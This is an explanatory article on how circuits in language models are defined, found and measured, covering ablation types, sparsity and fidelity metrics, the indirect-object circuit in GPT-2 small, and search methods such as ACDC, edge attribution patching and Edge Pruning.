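# Sparsity of circuits in language models: how few parts reproduce a behaviour

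## What a circuit is, and how its size and fidelity are measured

A circuit is a subset of a language model's parts that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task while everything else is off. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedure a trained network carries out on its inputs. Researchers look for circuits because a whole model is too large to read, while a person could go through a few dozen parts one at a time. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of the early circuit work used, has about 124 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Published estimates of how few parts are enough differ a good deal, partly because models and tasks differ, but also because research groups count different parts, replace the removed parts with different things, and set different standards for how closely a circuit must match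 the model's behaviour.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They named this task indirect object identification, and later work on circuits has often returned to it. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average.

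The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector, step by step, and the running sum is the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, describe it as a main channel whose contents every component can read and modify. One layer has several attention heads h₁ … hₙ, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer m:

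x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Because outputs are added together, the output of an early head is still one term of the sum that a much later layer takes as input. Every part therefore feeds directly into every part after it.

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. A head's query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the information comes from, and its output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head does with it. Leaving out the bias terms, the head gives each pair of positions i and j the score x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d, where d is the head's internal width. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights α_ij that add up to one. The head then adds Σ_j α_ij x_j W_OV to the residual stream at position i. In the example sentence, a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary", and its output-value matrix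 can turn the vector there into one that makes "Mary" more likely as the next token. Wang and colleagues found several heads that do this and called them name movers.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

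### Cutting the model down

Circuit researchers draw the model as a graph, so that a circuit can be described as a subset of its parts. Each node is one unit of computation, for instance a neuron or a whole component (an attention head or an MLP layer), and each edge is a connection through which one node's output reaches another. Replacing a node's output changes what all later nodes receive, while replacing the value on an edge changes what only one node receives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this makes edge replacement more exact. A model also has far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), while Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report about 32,000 edges for it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

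Ablation means switching off a part of the model. The transformer still needs a value in place of that part's output, so the experimenter has to supply one. For example, ablating a name mover head on the Mary and John sentence requires choosing a value to replace the head's output.

- Zero ablation puts a vector of zeros in place of the head's output, as if the head did not exist.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in them. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and loses which name.
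- Counterfactual ablation puts in the output that the head has on one other prompt, say "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The literature also has the names resample ablation and interchange intervention for this.

Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest choice and probably the crudest. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed it. They also had to consider which prompts to average over. One name occurs twice in every indirect-object sentence, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is a large part of the solution. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another prompt, following an earlier argument that zeros and averages both push the model away from any state it could normally be in.

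The choice of ablation can determine which parts belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this on a toy transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had written its weights. At each position, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries no useful information except the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information and the model fails, so the edge has to stay in the circuit. Counterfactual ablation preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be removed. Both results are correct, but for slightly different tasks, since zero ablation requires the circuit to work out positions and counterfactual ablation supplies them. Similarly, in the Mary sentence, zero ablation requires the circuit to establish that a name is due, while mean ablation supplies that information.

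A mask records which parts of the model stay in the circuit, using one number per part. In the simplest case, 1 means keep and 0 means ablate. Many methods learn the mask by gradient descent, which needs values that vary smoothly, so a part with mask value m contributes m times its ordinary value plus (1 − m) times its replacement. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, train such masks by minimising the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the mask values. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit that usually matches the full model less closely. A part with a mask value of 0.3 is only partly included, so counting the parts in a circuit requires a cutoff. When Conmy and colleagues adapted an older mask-learning method, they rounded every value to 0 or 1 at the end of training so that they would be testing a real subnetwork.

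### Sparsity is a fraction

The usual way to state a circuit's size is as sparsity:

sparsity = 1 − (parts kept ÷ parts counted)

A circuit's sparsity depends on how the total number of parts is counted, and there are several reasonable ways to count it. A circuit of 100 parts is 90% sparse if the total is 1,000 and 99.9% sparse if the total is 100,000. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, which multiplies the total by the length of the prompt and can also raise the number kept. Ahmad and colleagues' masks for the indirect-object task are 91.32% sparse relative to the directions that could be pruned and 98.66% sparse relative to all the directions that matrices of that size could have.

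A count of parts is also a poor measure of how much of the network is left, because it counts a head and an MLP layer as one part each, whatever their size. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues' formulas, a head has 4 × d × d_head weights and an MLP layer has 2 × d × d_mlp, where d is the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer and an MLP four times as wide as the residual stream, so one MLP layer has as many weights as 24 heads.

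### How close is the copy?

Let p be the full model's probabilities for the next token and q the circuit's. The KL divergence, with the full model first, is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

summed over all tokens y and averaged over prompts. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two distributions are identical. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping them generally gives a different number. KL takes in the whole vocabulary, which makes it usable on any next-token task, as García-Carrasco and colleagues note in its favour. It ignores whether the full model was right, and it has no notion of which tokens the task is about. It also weights each token's error by p(y), so a token that the full model thinks very unlikely has little direct say.

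Exact match is the share of prompts on which p and q have the same top token. It does not measure how p and q differ on the other tokens, or how far the top token leads the second.

Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer, "Mary" minus "John" in the example. The logits of other tokens don't affect it, so a circuit could give "the" a higher logit than both names and still show a perfect logit difference.

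These measures can give conflicting results even with a vocabulary of three tokens. In the table, A is the right answer and B is the wrong answer chosen for comparison. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, the logit difference is ln(p(A)/p(B)).

| Full model (A, B, C) | Circuit (A, B, C) | KL, full model first | Same top answer? | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit |
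|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | about 0.005 nats | no | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | about 0.55 nats | yes | 2.89 | 0.29 |

The first circuit copies the full model almost perfectly but fails exact match, because the full model gave the top two answers nearly equal probability and a shift of five points reversed their order. The second circuit passes, although it turns a confident answer into a weak preference and its KL is about a hundred times larger. Exact match alone would rank the second circuit above the first. I think the better ranking depends on the purpose. Exact match may be enough for predicting the model's answers, but not for explaining its confidence.

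Task scores such as the logit difference have no natural scale, so researchers normalise them. Write m(S) for the average score when only the parts in S are intact and the experimenter has ablated the rest. Arora and colleagues then define

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness score = (m(everything but the circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing))

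A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. Both measures are calculated from the task score, so they share its limitations. If the fully ablated model in the table had a logit difference of zero, the second circuit's faithfulness would be only 0.10, even though exact match is perfect on that prompt. The fully ablated model's score also affects the result. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 2/3. Wang and colleagues compare the circuit's score directly with the full model's, which would give 75%.

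An average fidelity score can hide large mismatches on individual prompts, and it depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 287%, because the model's logit difference on the second prompt is close to zero. Miller and colleagues found the same effect on the real indirect-object circuit. Averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and a few single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

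A good task score can be a sign that an intervention has damaged the model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced the attention outputs of GPT-2 small with approximate reconstructions, one layer at a time. In the later layers, the logit difference went up, which looks like an improvement. But the KL divergence was also high, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the replacement was probably breaking something.

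### Fidelity as a curve over size

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without its fidelity, and each pair of size and fidelity is only one point on a curve. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, gives two such points. With 79 heads, the circuit alone keeps about 60% of the task margin. With 189 heads, it does better than the intact model. Either number could be reported as the size of the circuit. As a control, the study also tested a random set of about 79 heads from the same layers, which did hardly any better than no heads at all, so the 60% depends on which heads are kept.

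A circuit can score higher than the full model because some of the model's parts work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the name they attend to. A circuit without these heads can do better on the task than the full model, but it is a less accurate copy of that model. Faithfulness can therefore rise above 1 and then fall as the circuit grows, a pattern that a measurement at one circuit size doesn't show.

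To draw the curve, experimenters usually rank all the parts by estimated importance, keep the top k, and measure fidelity for many values of k. This makes it easy to compare two methods at equal size or equal fidelity. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to reduce the curve to one number, which differ in whether they reward or penalise overshoot.

### Sufficient and necessary

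Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. Testing whether the model fails without the circuit requires a separate experiment, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary model that has two identical pathways and gives the right answer if either of them does. Either pathway is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, but an account that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model does. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do little copying, took over. They named these heads backup name movers.

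Backup parts can compensate for a removed part, which makes it hard to judge parts one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children throwing stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown, so by the test of removal her throw made no difference. On the indirect-object task, removal alone gives the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. When the experimenters hold other heads downstream at their ordinary values, so that these cannot compensate, the effect is 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

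The completeness score is the simplest test of whether a whole circuit is necessary. A value near zero means that the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report "kill", which equals 1 minus the completeness score if the ablation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed 75 circuits from models of the Pythia family, and accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. It gives those six a "completeness" of 0.998, so a value near 1 on its scale evidently means that the circuit is necessary. Wang and colleagues use "completeness" for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the model should perform similarly whichever subset of the circuit's heads one removes from both.

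If performance on a task collapses when some parts are removed, that does not by itself show that the parts are specific to the task. Some parts serve nearly every task, and removing them would ruin performance on this one along with the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also subtract the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks from the damage to this task.

A circuit's measured size can vary greatly depending on whether we look for the edges sufficient to produce a behaviour or the edges necessary for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, distinguish living from non-living things. The sufficient circuits were often large, yet ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models.

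A model can have several minimal circuits of different sizes for the same task. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "minimal" set, which has no smaller subset that would still do, from the "smallest" set. Their example is a server that goes down if its power supply fails or if both of its mirrored disks fail. The power supply alone is a minimal cause, and so is the pair of disks, although the pair is twice the size. Pruning a model until nothing more can be removed ends at one of its minimal circuits, and which one may depend on the order of the cuts. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small already allow 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, far too many to try, so a published circuit size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would pass the same test.

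## Attention heads and edges: the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Much of the later work on circuit size builds on this experiment, and their circuit became the usual test case for automatic search methods. Researchers have since counted its size in edges instead of heads and scored it under other ablations, which changed both its size and its score.

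### Twenty-six heads, found by hand

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two names, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops where the other name should come. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. The heads seem to do much the same. To find them, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they named path patching. Path patching replaces one head's output with what that head produces on a sentence about three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen receiver. If the logit difference then drops a lot, the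 receiver depends on that head.

With the final logits as the receiver, three heads, the name movers, stood out. To check that these heads copy names, the experimenters took the vector at a name's position, passed it through a head's output-value matrix and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The experimenters then searched for the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and found four that read from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name. In a further round, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

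The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including the backup name movers and the heads that push against the right answer. These are 18% of the model's 144 heads. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head at each token position as a separate node. With the rest of the attention layers mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

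Both percentages describe attention only, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact. In early tests they could ablate any single MLP layer except the first without much harm, but when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The twelve MLP layers hold twice as many weights as all the attention heads together.

The paper also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads and some of the duplicates. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so half the heads would have been enough if sufficiency were the only test. The reason for using the larger circuit is the completeness test, in which the same set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both the circuit and the full model, and the two should then score about the same.

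There are far too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. When K was a random set or a whole class of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, but the 13-head circuit did not. The third method was a greedy search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. It found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the two circuits did about equally badly. The 26-head circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model can use for the task.

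The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. A backup name mover does little while the ordinary name movers work, so removing it alone would not show whether it is needed. The experimenters can therefore remove another set of heads first, then measure how much the score changes when they also remove the head in question. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a weak standard, and the result also depends on choosing a suitable set for each head.

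The circuit did allow a prediction about the whole model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence in the middle that named Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

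### ACDC: one edge at a time

The manual search took a lot of effort and judgement. Conmy and colleagues automated the part that consists of repeated ablations, with an algorithm they named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The user supplies prompts, a counterfactual prompt for each, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
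2. Take the next node and go through the edges that lead into it, one by one.
3. For each edge, replace the value it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their replacements.
4. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model and the current circuit. If the rise is less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Go on until no nodes are left.

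The threshold τ limits how much the divergence can rise at each step but not the total rise, so thousands of removals that each raise it by slightly less than τ can add up to a large divergence. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which ones it keeps. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other makes up for the loss, and then keeps the second because nothing is left to replace it.

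For the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, so the edges they found might not serve other templates. One run, with a threshold of τ = 0.0575, kept nine heads, all of which belong to the hand-found circuit, but it missed the negative heads. Another run, with a much lower threshold of τ = 0.00398, kept 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. It included the negative heads and several heads that the manual search had not reported.

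To compare the two approaches, they also had to express the hand-found circuit in edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, and added the connections to and from the MLP layers. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the total. Its KL divergence from the full model is 0.44, and its logit difference on these prompts is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Some of these edges are probably superfluous, since the conversion included every link between two classes even if no one had tested it.

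The best-known ACDC count comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found a circuit for this by hand, which Conmy and colleagues wrote out as 262 edges with a KL divergence of 0.078. Its probability difference, the probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, was 72%, compared with 84% for the full model. ACDC selected 68 edges, or 0.2% of the model's edges, all of them among those found by hand. However, that run minimised the loss in probability difference instead of KL divergence, and the KL figure of 0.078 is for the hand-found circuit, which is almost four times as large.

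ACDC's trade-offs are easier to see in a small model trained on text and Python code. The model has four attention layers, no MLPs and 1,377 edges, and its task is to predict which argument a function's documentation will describe next.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
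| Found by hand, written as edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The two smallest circuits have negative logit differences, so on average they favour the wrong name, and neither does the task by itself. They closely resemble each other, which Conmy and colleagues count as a success for ACDC, and it is one if the aim is to find what people found. The table entries for circuits that do the task by themselves are 98 and 258.

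The choice of search metric also matters. When Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits with a high logit difference on the indirect-object task, they could reach values above 15, about four times the full model's, so these circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour. They recommend KL divergence because any departure from the model's output increases it.

They also ran the search methods on networks with scrambled weights, where there should be no circuit to find. All the methods reached a much lower KL on the trained network. But two older pruning methods, which they had adapted for comparison, also lowered the KL somewhat on the scrambled networks. This suggests that a flexible enough search can find a "circuit" where none exists.

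### Scoring all the edges at once

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. In 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed a shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP). Instead of making each replacement, it estimates the effect from the slope of the metric. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂x

where a is u's output on the ordinary prompt, a′ its output on the counterfactual prompt, x the input to v, and M the metric. The difference a′ − a measures how much the value would change, and the gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to a change there. Two forward passes supply the outputs and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, explains. The user then keeps the k edges with the largest scores.

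The estimate is exact only if the metric responds linearly. Suppose part of the network computes min(x, 1), and x is 3 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Replacing 3 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. But at x = 3 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuits to edit what a model knows, attributes "broken" circuits that lack important intermediate nodes to this effect.

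In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a fix called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points on the way from the counterfactual input to the ordinary one. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. The method requires a few more passes through the model.

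Both versions score each edge with the rest of the model intact, so they don't account for how an edge's importance changes once thousands of others are removed, as they are in a small circuit.

### Edge Pruning: learning all the masks together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, dealt with this by optimising over all the edges jointly. Each edge has a mask value that mixes the ordinary and the counterfactual output, and each node receives the sum of these mixtures over its incoming edges. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the sparsity towards a rising target.

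An ordinary transformer adds all outputs into one residual stream, so every later node receives the same sum. Here each node receives its own mixture, so the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory. Edge masks alone also tended to get stuck at low sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added masks for whole nodes, which can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once. At the end of training, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

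They compared the methods on GPT-2 small at the same sparsity, 96.6%, using a version of the indirect-object task with 30 templates. They measured the results on prompts that the search had not used, which most earlier work did not do.

| Method | KL, 200 search prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 search prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
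| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the KL divergence of a random choice between the two names at 0.69, and at this sparsity ACDC and EAP both do worse. EAP is by far the fastest method on a small set of prompts, but more prompts don't reduce its error, presumably because the error comes from the approximation and not from a shortage of data.

The three circuits in the comparison are also about as large as the hand-found one. A sparsity of 96.6% leaves roughly 1,100 of GPT-2 small's edges, and the hand-found circuit has 1,041, with a KL of 0.44. That KL comes from a single template, so it doesn't show that Edge Pruning halved the error. Comparing circuits at equal fidelity is a fairer measure of progress. On the 30-template task, an Edge Pruning circuit with about 400 edges (98.8% sparsity) matched the model as well as an ACDC circuit with about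 1,050 (96.8%).

Edge Pruning's advantage depends on the task. With one template, or when the model only has to choose between "he" and "she", the older methods came close to it at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that judging edges one at a time is good enough for simple tasks.

Exact match gave the same ranking. Edge Pruning's circuits agreed with the full model's top answer more often than the others did, with the widest margin on the 30-template task. Agreement weakens at very high sparsity. On the pronoun task, a circuit of 99.79% sparsity, or about 70 edges, had a KL of 0.49 and an exact match of 64%. On the greater-than task, a circuit of 99.77% sparsity had a KL of 0.40 over the hundred two-digit numbers. The paper shows these two circuits because they are small enough to draw on a page, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that they perform worse than the denser circuits behind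 the main results.

Rerunning Edge Pruning with different random starting masks gave nearly the same sparsity and KL but different circuits. Over twelve runs, the overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all the edges in either) was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. Two circuits of 1,000 edges with an overlap of 0.6 share 750 edges, and each has 250 that the other lacks. The size of an Edge Pruning circuit is therefore more reproducible than its exact set of edges, at least for the part of the circuit where the model has alternatives.

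### Why large models look sparser

Bhaskar and colleagues then moved to CodeLlama-13B, which has about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 small. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that explain the task in an instruction, and another using prompts that give three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

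| Circuit | Edges kept | Edges in the model | Edge sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, by hand (GPT-2 small) | 1,041 | 32,923 | 96.8% |
| Greater-than, ACDC (GPT-2 small) | 68 | 32,923 | 99.8% |
| Boolean expressions, instruction (CodeLlama-13B) | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 99.97% |
| Boolean expressions, examples (CodeLlama-13B) | 1,464 | 3,872,820 | 99.96% |

The instruction circuit happens to have exactly as many edges as the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small. There is therefore as much to read in both, even though the instruction circuit is 99.97% sparse and the GPT-2 small circuit is 96.8% sparse.

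The difference arises because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and each input can read from every component in the earlier layers. A model with N heads therefore has 3N inputs, each able to read from about N/2 earlier heads on average, which gives roughly 1.5 × N² edges. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so about 31,000 edges. CodeLlama-13B has 1,600 heads (40 in each of 40 layers), about 11 times as many, and so about 3.8 million edges, about 120 times as many.

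A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore looks sparser in a larger model, even though it is no simpler. So does a circuit that grows in proportion to the model's number of heads. If the hand-found circuit had eleven times as many edges, to match the larger number of heads in CodeLlama-13B, it would have about 11,500 and would still count as 99.7% sparse in that model. A sparsity above 99.96% shows that a circuit uses a tiny fraction of the possible edges, but comparing it with a percentage from GPT-2 small gives almost no indication of which model needs fewer parts.

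The CodeLlama circuits reproduce the full model's answers well but not perfectly. The instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 90.00% of prompts and the examples circuit on 91.25%, where random guessing between the two possible answers would agree half the time. The instruction circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model, a smaller drop than the exact-match figure might suggest. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit was right where the model was wrong on about 3.6% of prompts, which raises its accuracy but makes it a worse explanation of the model.

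The two circuits share 653 edges, which alone reach 72.5% accuracy on the instruction prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model handles both kinds of prompt with largely the same mechanism. A thousand edges, down from four million, are still too many for a person to follow, and the researchers interpreted only a small part of the circuit. In one pair of heads, the first seems to pass the left operand to "and" or "or", and the second seems to combine it with the right operand.

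### One circuit, many scores

The figures so far come from different ablations, and Miller and colleagues measured how much such differences affect the result. They kept the hand-found indirect-object circuit fixed and repeated the original test, changing one experimental choice at a time. In the original test, the circuit had reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores.
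- **The replacement value.** Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Scores were consistently lower when the experimenters ablated at every position than when they respected the positions named in the circuit.
- **The prompts.** The circuit did better when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") than when it came second.
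- **The size of the average.** The original test had computed its mean activations from about seven sentences per template. The more sentences went into the average, the higher the score.

Edge ablation at the named positions is the test that best fits Wang and colleagues' claims about their circuit. Under that test the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit overshoots the full model. Miller and colleagues argue that this result would have made the original team much less confident and might have led them to choose other edges. Miller and colleagues also saw similar swings in two other published circuits, one for Python documentation and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

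An experimenter also has to decide whether to start from the ordinary prompt and destroy information, or to start from the counterfactual prompt and restore it. The second approach is a weaker test because the signal from the circuit's restored activations can still reach later parts through edges outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit, as in the first approach, blocks those routes. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known circuit papers, including those behind the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, and found that no two had made all the same choices.

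The choice of ablation affects the search for a circuit as much as the test of it. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC's edges matched the hand-found indirect-object circuit, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.87 with counterfactual ablation and 0.54 with zero ablation. On two toy transformers with known algorithms, however, only zero ablation recovered the reference circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in how the task was defined, because the references listed the edges needed under zero ablation. When they drew up new references for counterfactual ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered those perfectly.

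This makes 87% hard to use as a benchmark. A later circuit that scores 95% with edge ablation may reproduce the model's behaviour less accurately than the original circuit, and a circuit may be smaller because its ablation method leaves more of the task's computation intact.

### Edge methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make the quick estimates more reliable, since ablating every edge is infeasible for large models. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the product form of EAP but replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total amount of attribution from one layer to the next. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it needs only one backward pass, whereas EAP-IG averages over several points. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient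 changes.

Wang and colleagues treated a head at two token positions as two nodes, while ACDC and Edge Pruning treat it as one, mainly because the graph would otherwise become much larger. In the Python documentation task, one head does different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their graph cannot separate them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports refinements from 2025 that again take positions into account when scoring edges. The counts from these refinements will not be comparable with those from ACDC.

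Every method described so far also needs a counterfactual prompt that lines up with the original, token by token. Swapping the names is enough for "Mary and John", but for ordinary prose or a problem with several steps, there may be no obvious alternative that differs only in the relevant respect. For this reason, *Beyond Patching* (2026) looks for circuits through a spectral analysis of gradients, without a counterfactual prompt. This would allow many more behaviours to be studied, although testing the resulting circuit still requires choosing some value for the parts outside it.

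Researchers now combine the fast and slow methods by ranking edges with an attribution score, then confirming the leading candidates by actually ablating them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes this routine as common. Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested a similar combination, with EAP as a first pass before Edge Pruning. The risk is that an edge with a wrongly low score never reaches the second stage. Edges are also coarse units, however good the ranking, because keeping one means keeping everything that a head sends along it, even if the task uses only a few of the directions in that output.

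## Singular directions of weight matrices in GPT-2 small

An attention head multiplies vectors by matrices, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simpler pieces. Experimenters can keep or remove each piece separately, which lets them look for circuits inside a head. Ahmad and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, and also decomposed the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left intact. On three tasks, they could remove 91% to 97% of the pieces while keeping the KL divergence from the full model at or below 0.23 nats. One to three thousand pieces still remained per task, and it is not obvious that these pieces are the right units for describing what the model does.

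### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix M as a sum of pieces σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. Each piece takes the amount of the direction u_k in the input, multiplies it by a strength σ_k (the singular value), and adds that much of the direction v_k to the output:

x M = Σ_k σ_k (x · u_k) v_kᵀ

The u directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v directions. Each piece counts as one singular direction. Here is a small example, with semicolons between the rows:

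[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first piece, with a strength of 4, adds the two input numbers and puts twice their sum in both output positions. The second piece, with a strength of 2, subtracts the second input number from the first and puts the difference in the first output position and its negative in the second. For the input (1, 0), the two pieces give (2, 2) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1), the same output as the original matrix gives.

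The residual stream of GPT-2 small is 768 numbers wide, but an attention head compresses each vector to 64 numbers before comparing it with others. The head's 768-by-768 query-key matrix therefore has only 64 directions with nonzero singular values.

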